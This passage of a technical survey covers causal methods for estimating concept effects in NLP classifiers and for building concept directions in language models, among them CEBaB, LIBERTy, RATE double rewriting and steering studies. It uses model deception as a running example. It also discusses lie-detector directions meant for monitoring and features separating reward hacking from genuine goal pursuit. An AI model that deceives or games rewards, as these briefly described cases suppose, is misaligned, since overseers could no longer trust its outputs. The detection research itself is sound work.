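In another experiment, the concept was a topic common in film reviews. Controlling for two related topics instead of one lowered the estimated effect from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced dataset. Feder and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the extra control removed confounding. But there were no counterfactual texts for topics to check this, so the control could equally have removed part of the effect. It is also hard to change one topic alone, because a text's topic shares add up to one and lowering one share must raise another.

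### CEBaB and its edited restaurant reviews

Deleting adjectives can leave unnatural sentences, and templates produce simple ones. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to write the counterfactuals. They started with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change what a review said about one of four aspects: food, service, ambiance or noise. An editor might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint, or remove the lobster altogether, and had to leave everything else as it was. (LIBERTy, a later benchmark, uses language models to write the counterfactuals.)

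The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers judged whether each text was positive or negative about the aspect or did not mention it, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority judgment matched what the editor had been asked to write.

Two versions of a review that differ in one aspect form an edit pair. Abraham and colleagues used these pairs to measure how an aspect affects human ratings and a BERT classifier's ratings. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

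| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranks the aspects in the same order as people do but reacts too strongly to service and ambiance. An accurate explanation of BERT should report an effect of 1.42 for service, even though the effect on human readers is 0.98.

An average effect also depends on which texts it is averaged over. Changing food from negative to unmentioned adds an average of 1.37 stars to the human rating, and changing it from unmentioned to positive adds 1.02. These sum to 2.39, but changing food directly from negative to positive adds 1.84. The totals can differ because the three averages come from different sets of edit pairs.

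The main test in CEBaB concerns single reviews. The individual causal concept effect of an edit is

ICaCE = N(x′) − N(x)

where x is a review, x′ its edited version, and N the classifier's list of probabilities for one to five stars. Each explanation method estimates this difference without seeing x′, and its error is the average distance between the estimate and the true difference. Abraham and colleagues measured the distance in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the change across the five probabilities, the norm difference compares only its size, and Euclidean distance combines the two.

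They compared six methods with a simple form of matching. To estimate what would happen if the food in a review were bad, matching looks for another diner's review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise, and subtracts the classifier's outputs. A separate model predicts the labels. Another method, the S-Learner, fits a regression of the classifier's output on all four labels and then changes one of them. ConceptSHAP averages a concept's contribution over all combinations of the other concepts. These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

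| Method | Direction | Size | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ConExp | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Matching was the best method for size and nearly the best for direction, and most of the more elaborate methods did worse. Only the S-Learner and INLP came close to it overall or beat it on any measure by more than a negligible margin. The S-Learner, like matching, holds the other aspects fixed. INLP's result for direction did not hold for every model. With GPT-2, its direction error was 1.00, the same as a random guess.

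Balancing the other aspects may explain some of the success of matching and the S-Learner. ConExp and the S-Learner both use the change the editor made, but only the S-Learner accounts for the other aspects, and its errors are lower on all three measures. However, the methods also differ in the information they receive. CausaLM, INLP, TCAV and ConceptSHAP receive no information about whether the food is supposed to get better or worse. Matching has the further advantage of subtracting the classifier's actual output for the review, N(x), so it has to estimate only the output for the edited review. ConExp, by contrast, gives the same estimate for every review that undergoes the same change.

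TCAV's poor result is weak evidence about concept directions in general. In this test, its direction separated reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that do not. Such a direction mixes praise and complaints, so it cannot indicate whether a change in food should raise or lower the rating. As expected, its direction error equaled that of a random guess.

No method could have reached an error of zero, because writers can meet the same editing goal in different ways. CEBaB contains two independent edits for each of 176 combinations of a review and an editing goal. The final ratings of the two edits differ, though in most pairs by at most one star.

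### Why these tests say little about mediators

All of these studies concern concepts that occur together, which is how confounding arises. None of them varies a path from one concept through another to the output. In the bar images, recoloring changes only the color, so the total and direct effects are the same.

The structural model for CaCE does not allow such a path between listed concepts, because the intervention leaves every concept except C₀ at the value h gave it. In the backup lie example from the first section, if deception and length are both listed, changing deception leaves length alone and CaCE is a direct effect. If only deception is listed, g can make the lie longer, and CaCE includes the effect of the extra words. CaCE therefore depends on which properties the researcher lists as concepts.

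CausaLM requires the researcher to decide what the model should retain. Feder and colleagues point out that mentioning a politician affects the choice of adjectives. The politician is then a confounder for the effect of adjectives, so retaining the politician is correct when estimating that effect. But adjectives are a mediator for the effect of the politician, so retaining them when estimating that effect would remove part of the total effect.

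CausaLM discusses a similar case with clinical notes. A patient's depression influences the treatment the doctor recommends, and the recommendation shapes the note. CausaLM's estimate for depression would combine its direct effect with its effect through the recommendation. According to the paper, a model cannot forget the depression and retain everything about the recommendation, because the recommendation carries information about the depression. CausaLM was never tested on such a case against a known answer.

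Abraham and colleagues call the four aspects "mediating concepts", meaning that they come between the diner's experience and the review, but their diagram has no arrows from one aspect to another. In a real restaurant, one aspect might affect another. A loud room could make the food seem worse, and the total effect of noise would then include the resulting complaints about the food. The editors had to leave the food aspect unchanged, so the 0.72 stars for noise exclude any such indirect effect.

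However, the editors were free to change length and wording, and they often rewrote a large part of the review. Removing every mention of the food, for example, will usually make a review shorter. The measured effects are therefore direct with respect to the other labeled aspects, which were held fixed, but total with respect to unlabeled properties such as length. Separating the effect of length would require two edits of the same review with the same goal, one unrestricted and one kept to the original length. The 176 double edits can't be used for this because both editors had the same instructions.

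### From a classifier's output to a concept direction

None of these experiments measured whether balancing improves a concept direction, so any conclusion about directions is an inference, though a fairly safe one for confounding. In most classifiers, the score for a class, before it is converted into a probability, is w · h plus a constant, where h is the last layer's activations and w is a vector of weights. The plain difference in average scores is then w · d, where d is the difference in mean activations, and the true average effect on the score is w · TE, where TE is the total effect on the activations. If w · d and w · TE differ, d and TE must differ too.

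The reverse does not hold. In the two-axis example, where 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones are red, d is (0.2, 1) and TE is (0, 1). Color changes the activations, but its true effect on the output is zero because the output depends only on orientation. A zero CaCE shows only that the classifier does not use the concept, and someone could still build a color detector from the same layer.

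The error also differs in size between the output and the direction. In this example, the plain difference at the output is entirely wrong, because all of it comes from orientation, but d is only 11 degrees from the correct direction. With 99% and 1% red, d becomes (0.98, 1) and the angle grows to 44 degrees. These angles depend on the invented scales of the axes. In a network where orientation has a much longer axis than color, even the mild imbalance could make d point mostly along orientation.

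The ranking of methods in CEBaB is harder to transfer to concept directions, because Abraham and colleagues scored predictions for single reviews. A difference of means depends only on averages, so poor matches for individual reviews matter less in a large dataset. Matching might therefore estimate a concept direction better than its errors in the table suggest, as long as the matched reviews do not differ systematically in an unlabeled property.

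The edit pairs would allow a direct test. A researcher could run a language model on the 898 pairs in which the sentiment about food changes from negative to positive, average the differences in activations, and compare the result with directions computed from the unedited reviews, with and without balancing the other three aspects. The original comparison does not include a direction computed from the edited pairs, because its methods did not train on them.

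## Tests with counterfactual texts written by language models: LIBERTy and RATE

Human edits like those in CEBaB are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers now often have language models write the counterfactuals. They must then decide which other properties the model may change along with the concept, and deal with changes they didn't ask for.

### Putting the causal diagram into the prompt

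Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used a causal diagram to derive the instructions for the language model in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. They name the concept to change and tell the model to keep the confounders fixed. The model is also told to keep the mediators fixed if the researcher wants the direct effect, but not if the researcher wants the total effect.

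Their example is a patient's message to a doctor that describes a bad cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste. In the diagram, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, and a bad cough can make the throat sore. The loss of taste is therefore on a back-door path, and the sore throat is a mediator. For the direct effect of the cough, they asked GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms. For the total effect, they asked it to keep only the loss of taste and told it that a cough can affect the throat.

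They show two rewrites from the second prompt, one that reduces the sore throat to a slight soreness and one that leaves it almost unchanged. Real patients would vary too, but the estimate is correct only if the rewriter makes the sore throat milder as often as a weaker cough would. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that language models may get this frequency wrong and suggest reweighting the rewrites.

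They tested the approach on CEBaB with five classifiers. The table gives the average error, where lower is better.

| Method | One counterfactual | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three example edits | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching on a representation trained for the purpose | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on the other aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
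| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated counterfactuals had about half the error of the simple matching that did well in the original comparison. But the reference answers were human edits, so the test partly measures how well a model imitates a human editor. T5, a small model trained on human edits of this kind, did best. CEBaB's diagram also has no arrows between aspects, so holding every other aspect fixed is the right instruction there, and the result is not evidence about mediators.

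Gat and colleagues also prove that approximate counterfactuals rank the effects of concepts in the correct order on average. The proof assumes that the errors in the classifier's output average to zero. A rewriter that corrects spelling whenever it edits a text can violate this assumption.

### How LIBERTy makes a counterfactual

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced human edits with a process they control from the start. For a dataset of job applicants' personal statements, the process works as follows.

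1. They write a causal graph with an equation for each concept. Gender, race and age affect education. Education and age affect work experience and socioeconomic status, and these concepts in turn affect volunteering and certificates.
2. They draw random noise for each equation and compute the applicant's concept values.
3. They draw a persona, which contains job-related facts about an invented applicant, and a template, which is an outline based on a real personal statement. GPT-4o writes the statement from the concept values, the persona and the template. It always picks the most probable next token, so the same input should give the same text.
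4. For the counterfactual, they change one concept, keep all the noise, and recompute every concept downstream. GPT-4o then writes a new statement with the same persona and template.

The equation for education shows how a change spreads:

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

The result is rounded to one of four levels. For a woman whose race and age both have code 1 and whose noise is 0.35, the total is 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender to male adds 0.4, and the new total of 1.55 rounds to 2, a master's degree. The new statement describes a man with a master's degree, who may also have more work experience. An editor following CEBaB's rules would have changed the gender and kept the bachelor's degree.

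LIBERTy's reference is therefore a total effect, while CEBaB's is direct with respect to the other aspects. The two can differ greatly. In this graph, gender affects an applicant's quality only through education and the variables education affects, so its direct effect on quality is zero. Its total effect is 0.369, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three quality levels. Education's total effect is 1.357.

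The fixed template limits what this total effect can include. If lying made answers longer by changing their structure, a template that held the structure fixed would remove part of that effect. A researcher adapting LIBERTy to deception should therefore use a template to fix only properties that deception does not change.

GPT-4o also makes changes that are not in the graph. In one pair, only the applicant's socioeconomic status changes, from low to medium, but the new statement adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the data, so by their definition these additions are part of the effect. For a concept direction, they could be off-target changes. They average out over many pairs only if GPT-4o adds such achievements equally often when it raises the applicant's status and when it lowers it.

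Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts and found that the texts expressed 94% of the concept values. For the personal statements, the figure was only 85%, so some reference pairs do not fully express the intended change.

### Why matching beat generated counterfactuals

LIBERTy has three datasets. In the first, a nurse talks to a human resources officer, and a model predicts whether the nurse will experience workplace violence. The second contains medical forum posts, from which a model predicts the disease. The third contains the personal statements.

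Toker and colleagues score each explanation method on its error, which is the average of the three distances used with CEBaB, and on its order-faithfulness. To measure order-faithfulness, they take two changes, such as a change of gender and a change of education, and check whether the method and the reference rank them in the same order by how much each raises the probability of a given class. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

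| Dataset | Pairs | Generated counterfactuals: error | Order | Fine-tuned matching: error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 1,317 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Disease | 932 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Personal statements | 998 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the generated counterfactuals by editing the original texts. Fine-tuned matching uses a model trained to predict the label. It selects texts that have the new concept value but are otherwise close to the original in that model's representation.

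On CEBaB, generated counterfactuals had clearly outperformed matching. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal in LIBERTy to its different reference counterfactuals. A language model can imitate a human edit, but in LIBERTy it would have to reproduce the effects of equations it has no access to. Matching avoids this problem because its candidates come from the same process as the originals.

This is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison also favors matching in other ways. The matching methods average three texts, and Gat and colleagues found that averaging lowers the error of every method. GPT-4o also wrote the originals and Gemini edited them, so any difference in how the two models write becomes part of the estimated effect. Matching avoids this problem because it compares GPT-4o texts with each other.

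The success of fine-tuned matching may not carry over to other data either. Its error was 0.16 when the classifier under study was DeBERTa, the same kind of model that did the matching, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues tried matching with a model fine-tuned to predict the star rating, and the error was 0.66, the same as for a random match. I would expect a poor result, because texts matched by a rating model will get similar ratings, which pulls the estimated effect toward zero. It is unclear why this didn't happen in LIBERTy.

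Two other matching methods look for texts in which all the other concepts, including the mediators, have the same values, so they estimate something close to a direct effect. Yet their errors against LIBERTy's total effects were 0.45 and 0.44, lower than the 0.55 for edits that were allowed to change mediators. Either the mediated part of the effects is small in these datasets, or the edits have other errors that outweigh it.

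### The comparison of four editing prompts

Toker and colleagues compared four prompts for generating counterfactuals, using the personal statements and three fine-tuned classifiers. The paper describes each prompt in the main text and prints its wording in an appendix, but for two of the prompts the description doesn't match the wording.

| Label | Description in the text | Wording in the appendix | Error | Order |
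|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only change | State only the change | Keep everything else unchanged | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix all | Hold all other concepts fixed | Linked concepts may need adjusting | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix confounders | Hold confounders fixed | Same as the description | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and confounders | Hold confounders fixed, let named mediators vary | Same as the description | 0.57 | 0.54 |

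According to the paper's text, the last prompt performs best, and the researchers used it in all their other experiments. But in their table it comes third on both measures, and "fix all" comes first. Swapped rows do not explain this, because for each classifier the last prompt's scores match those of generated counterfactuals in the main results. These figures are from the January 2026 preprint by Toker and colleagues, and the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 may differ.

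The interpretation of the table depends on which prompts the experiments actually used. If the descriptions are correct, holding mediators fixed gave better estimates of a total effect than letting them vary, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

One possible reason is that the mediators often stay the same in the reference too. Changing gender adds or subtracts 0.4 before rounding, which by the paper's equations changes the education level of just under 40% of applicants. For the rest, nothing changes except gender, so an edit that holds everything else fixed is correct. Volunteering and certificates have no mediators. The explanation doesn't work for every concept, however, because moving an applicant from the youngest to the oldest age group nearly always changes work experience.

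The other possible reason is that the rewriter is bad at deciding what should change. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues tested this ability with 2,377 short scenarios and everyday "what if" questions, and leading models averaged only 54%. In one scenario, a surgeon sees a fracture on a scan and schedules surgery. Asked what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy, Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture, which changes a cause of the decision instead of its consequences. In another, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the music and also cleared the clouds. Both models are much newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which edited the texts in LIBERTy. A rewriter that makes such mistakes may do less damage if the prompt forbids all other changes.

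If the wording in the appendix is correct, the prompt that fixed everything did worst, and the one that let all linked concepts change did best. This would support the paper's general claim that mediators should be free to vary, but not its choice of prompt. Naming the mediators may have led Gemini to change them more often than the equations do. The disputed prompt's heading in the appendix, "Fix All (Flexible Change)", fits either reading.

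The evidence is weak in any case. The best prompt's error is only 0.03 lower than that of the prompt the researchers used, the table gives no margins of error, and all four prompts did about equally well for one of the classifiers. The choice of prompt also doesn't affect the main result, since even the best prompt had a higher error than every matching method on the same three classifiers.

A new experiment could test whether the prompts work as intended. LIBERTy's graph can produce a second set of counterfactuals in which one concept changes and everything downstream keeps its old value, which would give the natural direct effect. If the prompts work, the prompt that holds mediators fixed should give results closer to this second reference, and the prompt that lets them change should give results closer to the original reference.

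### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses the unrequested changes that a language model makes when it rewrites a text. The paper studies reward models, which score responses to a prompt and which developers use to train language models. To measure how much a property such as positive tone affects a reward model's scores, a researcher can have a language model rewrite each response with the opposite tone and compare the scores. But GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, also corrects typos, so the difference in scores can include the effect of the typos.

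Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, changing the property back, and to compare the two rewritten versions with each other. The original is not part of the comparison. Let R be the reward, y the original response, and Re(y, w) a rewrite of y in which the property is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). For a response that has the property, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

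and for a response without it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over all responses estimates the average effect. The researcher does not have to list the confounders, because both versions come from the same response and share everything the rewriter does not change.

Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average under two assumptions:

- The off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may correct typos, for example, but it must be equally likely to do so when it makes a text positive as when it makes it negative.
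- The reward is a sum of two parts. One depends on the property and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and the other depends on what the rewriter may change by accident. Typos must therefore cost a positive review as much as a negative one.

They present these conditions as sufficient, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer. They do not argue that real rewriters always meet them.

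The first experiment in the RATE paper tests whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward, which it should not. It adds typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. In one example, the review with typos has a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. A second rewrite, which starts with a vowel again, has the same reward of −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives an effect of −2, while the double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimates from single rewrites and from the plain difference of means became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

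The second experiment replaces the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measures the effect of length, which should have almost no influence on whether the classifier labels a review positive. The researchers selected samples of 9,374 reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the plain difference of means rose, the single-rewrite estimates stayed near zero but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimates did not change.

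With real reward models the true effects are unknown, but the plain difference of means gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long responses may be mostly an artifact of comparing plain means. However, they told GPT-4o to change only the length, and Hu and colleagues found that judges mostly reward the information that comes with length. A rewriter that adds words without adding information would miss this part of the effect, so the small estimates from double rewriting could be close to a direct effect of length while the total effect is larger.

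### Which off-target changes cancel

*RATE* does not discuss mediators. What follows is an inference from its formula, and no experiment has tested it.

Consider the versions of a text after rewriting, and let the outcome be the activations. Let z stand for everything the rewriter leaves alone, a for the direct effect of the concept, and r₁ and r₀ for the average contribution of the properties that the rewriter may alter, in versions with and without the concept. The double-rewrite estimate is then

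(z + a + r₁) − (z + r₀) = a + (r₁ − r₀)

Anything that contributes equally to both versions cancels out. This includes typo corrections, since neither version has any typos, and the words that came with the source of the text, which produced the error γb in the linear example from the first section.

Double rewriting preserves differences that the concept itself causes. If a lie takes 30 more words than the truth, a good rewriter adds about 30 words whenever it turns a true answer into a lie and removes about 30 when it does the reverse. The deceptive version is therefore longer after any number of rewrites, and r₁ − r₀ includes the effect of the extra words. Length is a mediator here, so double rewriting keeps part of the total effect that balancing length would have removed. The length difference also violates the first assumption, under which the estimate would have been the direct effect.

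The rewriter's own habits can vary with the concept in the same way. The prompts in the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues produced lies with nervous laughter and stage directions. A rewriter with this habit would add these theatrics whenever it writes a lie and remove them whenever it writes the truth, so their effect would remain in the estimate alongside that of the real mediators. The rewritten texts alone don't show which features are habits and which are mediators, so the researcher would have to compare them with lies that people or models told without being prompted to lie.

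Changes that build up over successive rewrites are a separate problem. Suppose a lie adds 30 words to an answer, and the rewriter adds another 10 with every edit. A deceptive answer of 130 words becomes an honest one of 110 and then a deceptive one of 150, so the two rewrites differ by 40 words. An honest answer of 100 words becomes a deceptive one of 140 and then an honest one of 120, a difference of 20. The average is the correct 30 if half of the texts start out deceptive, but 36 if 80% do. The first assumption excludes this case, because under it the off-target properties of each rewrite are drawn independently of the text before it.

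| Off-target change | Example | After double rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| The same in both versions | The rewriter corrects typos | Cancels |
| Grows with each rewrite | The rewriter adds 10 words every time | Cancels if equally many texts start with and without the concept |
| Follows the concept, as a mediator | A lie needs supporting detail | Remains, as part of the total effect |
| Follows the concept, as a habit of the rewriter | Lies come with stage directions | Remains, as an error |

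### Double rewriting for a concept direction

To apply the procedure to activations, a researcher can replace the reward R in both formulas with H, the vector of average activations at the chosen layer. The average of the resulting differences is the concept direction. The texts are fairly cheap to produce; Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

Double rewriting alone does not isolate the direct effect, because it does not remove the part of the effect that passes through mediators such as length. To hold length fixed, the researcher must also ask for both versions at the same length.

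The original texts are still useful for checking the result. The average difference in activations between the originals and their second rewrites, which have the same label, shows what the rewriter changes besides the concept. If a direction computed from single rewrites points partly along this difference and the double-rewrite direction does not, the second rewrite has removed an error. Comparing the lengths of the originals and their second rewrites also shows whether changes build up, as in the example above, where the texts grow by 20 words.

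A researcher can also repeat the typo experiment by adding typos to the deceptive originals only and recomputing the direction, which should not change. This tests only changes that are the same in both versions, so passing it doesn't show whether stage directions affect the result. LIBERTy's pairs would be a better test for changes that follow the concept, since the graph determines which listed concepts should change. The researcher would then compare the directions from single and double rewrites with a reference direction, the average difference in activations across the regenerated pairs.

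The second assumption is harder to satisfy for activations than for a reward, because it has to hold for every coordinate of the vector instead of for one number. It fails if a model represents deception differently in polished and sloppy text. The double-rewrite direction then describes deception in the rewriter's polished prose, which may be the wrong direction for a monitor that reads hastily typed messages. Researchers can get a first indication of this problem by scoring the original texts with the direction. If the direction separates the rewritten versions well but the originals poorly, they need a rewriter that preserves typos and clumsy phrasing.

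## Studies of concept directions in language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 examine concept directions themselves, so they can show what a direction picked up from its dataset. A few change one property of the texts and compare the directions computed before and after the change. Most of the others test a single carefully built dataset or try to clean a direction after computing it.

### Directions with and without balancing

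In their planted-topic experiment, Xenos and colleagues made topic a confounder by choosing the topics in each dataset. After they subtracted the known topic component from the skewed direction, it steered slightly better than a direction computed from data with natural topic proportions (0.583 against 0.565). Natural proportions may therefore also leave some of the topic component in the direction, although with ten concepts the small difference could be chance.

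The closest equivalent for deception is a pair of detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested on Llama 3.3 70B. The first learned from true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations, which the model made at a user's request. The second learned from the same statements, along with others about chemical symbols, and from questions that came with an order to answer falsely. A false answer to one of those questions follows the order, and the model is much more likely to give it than a true one. The table gives each detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

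| Test | Without forced false answers | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier examples make the false answer more probable | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The model's persona privately believes the false answer | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| The true answer breaks a formatting rule | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| True and false answers follow the same persona prompt | 0.885 | 0.976 |

The extra questions separate truth from obedience. Whether an answer obeys depends on both the instruction and the answer's truth, so obedience is partly an effect of the concept. A lie detector should ignore obedience, so the relevant effect is the concept's direct effect. The researchers added the missing true answers that disobey the instruction instead of selecting texts by obedience, so they did not condition on a collider.

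The new training data still doesn't fully balance obedience. Two thirds of the true answers obey, compared with one third of the false ones. A trained classifier can still work, because it only needs enough examples of each combination of truth and obedience to learn that obedience doesn't reliably predict truth. A difference of means over the same texts would keep a third of the original gap in obedience.

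The age direction that also changed gender came from Ekin and Gandelsman's work on the text encoder of an image generator. Gender was a confounder because the wording of the prompts set it along with age. Their remedy combines neutral wording ("young person", "old person") with averaging over only the words "young" and "old". The example images show a cleaner age change, but it is unclear from them which step helped. Averaging over only the concept words would be risky for a concept such as deception, because it discards the concept's effects on the rest of the text.

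*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) explicitly treats length as a mediator, although it measures outputs instead of activations. Giving a model a persona lengthened its answers and made it follow instructions less well. Across about 33,000 checks, the persona multiplied the odds of meeting a constraint by 0.124 (the total effect), or by 0.127 after adjustment for length (the direct effect). The extra length therefore explained little of the harm.

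### Steering that changes only the answer label

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a logic task in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct missed all 4,957 contradictions because it answered "entailment" almost every time. To correct this, they subtracted the model's mean activations on items it got wrong from its mean activations on items it got right, and added the difference at a late layer.

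Steering only the contradiction items brought accuracy to 100%. Applying the same vector to 500 entailment items reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% and produced 298 false "contradiction" answers.

The correct answer is a confounder in this dataset. It affects the wording of an item, and because the model nearly always answers "entailment", it also determines whether the model succeeds. The comparison of successes with failures is thus a comparison of entailments with contradictions. (By this reasoning the vector should push toward "entailment", yet in the experiment it pushed the other way.)

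Other tests also suggest that the vector changed the answer and not the reasoning. Adding a constant to the score of the answer label had the same effect on accuracy in three other reasoning tasks. Steering only at the answer token repaired every contradiction, while steering only during the reasoning repaired none.

The evidence on steering strength is less clear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength repairs contradictions without harming entailments, but their table shows 100% accuracy on the mixed dataset at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and accuracy collapses only at 1.5. If the table is right, the 40.4% partly reflects excessive strength. The vector could still simply bias the model toward one label, since a constant shift can produce perfect accuracy if the model already scores the two kinds of item differently.

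As a remedy, they suggest balancing successes and failures within each class. This cannot work for this model because it has no successful contradictions, so overlap fails completely. They also suggest removing the label directions from the vector or swapping the labels in the templates.

In one control, the researchers shuffled the success labels at random, and the resulting vector still flipped the model's answers. Random groups have the same expected mixture of items, so the difference between them should be small noise. But the researchers rescaled every vector to the same length before using it, which made noise as strong as signal. If activations vary mostly along the label axis, the noise will mostly lie along that axis too. Studies that use a shuffled control should therefore report the vector's length before rescaling.

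### Stories written from a shared setup

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (getting credit without doing the task). For each pair, a language model wrote a setup and then two stories from it, one for each side. They repeated this across five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two generator models, which gave 1,000 stories per side. They then computed the difference of means in six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

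This design balances language, genre and setup, which all precede the story, and lets length, tone and vocabulary vary with the concept, so it is reasonable for estimating a total effect. The main remaining risk is that the generator repeats patterns, such as giving every cruel character the same manner of speaking.

With 1,000 stories per side, directions computed from two separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of at least 0.994. This shows that little random error remains, but a consistent artifact would reproduce just as well. Directions from one generator's stories also separated the other generator's stories, with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998. This makes it less likely that the directions reflect habits peculiar to one generator, though the two generators may share some habits.

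The researchers also searched real conversations and web pages for the 128 texts that scored highest on each side of each feature. A judge model found at least 16 correct examples for 1,025 to 1,030 of the 1,036 features, depending on the model. This shows that the directions transfer to real text, but 16 is a lenient threshold when there are at least 128 candidates. The researchers did not build a version without shared setups, so it is unknown how much the balancing contributed.

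*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that, for all 171 emotions, the stories used to produce a direction scored at least 1.01 standard deviations above ordinary text, with a median of 2.08. However, the highest-scoring token was often an artifact unrelated to the emotion, which is a reason to check what a story-based direction responds to. Average scores over passages may therefore be reliable even when scores for individual words are not.

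Balancing is simpler for the meanings of single words. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) compute a direction from "treasury" to "bank" using lists of clues. Both lists contain clues such as "money" and "finance", while "teller" appears only for "bank" and "bonds" only for "treasury". They drop pairs of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens. List length is neither part of what "bank" means nor a consequence of it, so removing this difference doesn't remove any of the meaning.

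### Cleaning a direction after building the dataset

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used one to clean directions for six concepts, including sycophancy and refusal. They kept the k features whose average activity differed most between the two sets and set the rest to zero. For a difference of means, this amounts to

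d′ = d − Σ (āⱼ₁ − āⱼ₀)·wⱼ

where the sum runs over the discarded features, āⱼ₁ and āⱼ₀ are a feature's average activity in the two sets, and wⱼ is the vector it contributes.

The rule cannot remove a strong confounder. If deceptive texts are much longer, features for length differ greatly between the sets, so the rule keeps them. It discards the features that barely differ, and much of their contribution would shrink anyway with more data.

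Zhao and colleagues report that the best setting of k usually beats the original vector. But they tested only 50 prompts per concept, so one prompt is worth two percentage points, and picking the best of four settings favors their method. Averaging their Llama-3.1-8B results over the six concepts for each fixed k gives a weaker picture:

| Method | No cleaning | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
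|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

The numbers are increases in the share of outputs that match the desired behavior. Cleaning helped the difference of means slightly at three of the four settings and hurt the linear probe at all four.

The projection method of Xenos and colleagues removes what the target concept shares with other concepts. Adding five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, but performance declined between 20 and 50 concepts, possibly because some of the added concepts were related to the target.

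The projection doesn't use causal information, so it can wrongly remove a mediator or keep a confounder. If every emotion makes people write longer texts, length is a mediator for each emotion, but the projection may remove it as shared variation. If only the angry texts came from a particular forum, the forum's style is a confounder, but the projection may keep it as specific to anger.

*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) changes the weights of the texts and leaves the dimensions unchanged. It gives more weight to the examples that contribute most to the model's representation of the concept. The weighted versions of the method reduced toxicity and increased truthfulness more than the unweighted versions did. Because the weights apply only to texts that show the concept, they can unbalance a dataset. If the most clearly toxic comments are also the shortest, giving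 them more weight widens the length gap between toxic and non-toxic comments. Comparing the weighted averages of each covariate between the two groups would reveal this.

### Sood's tests for nuisance leakage

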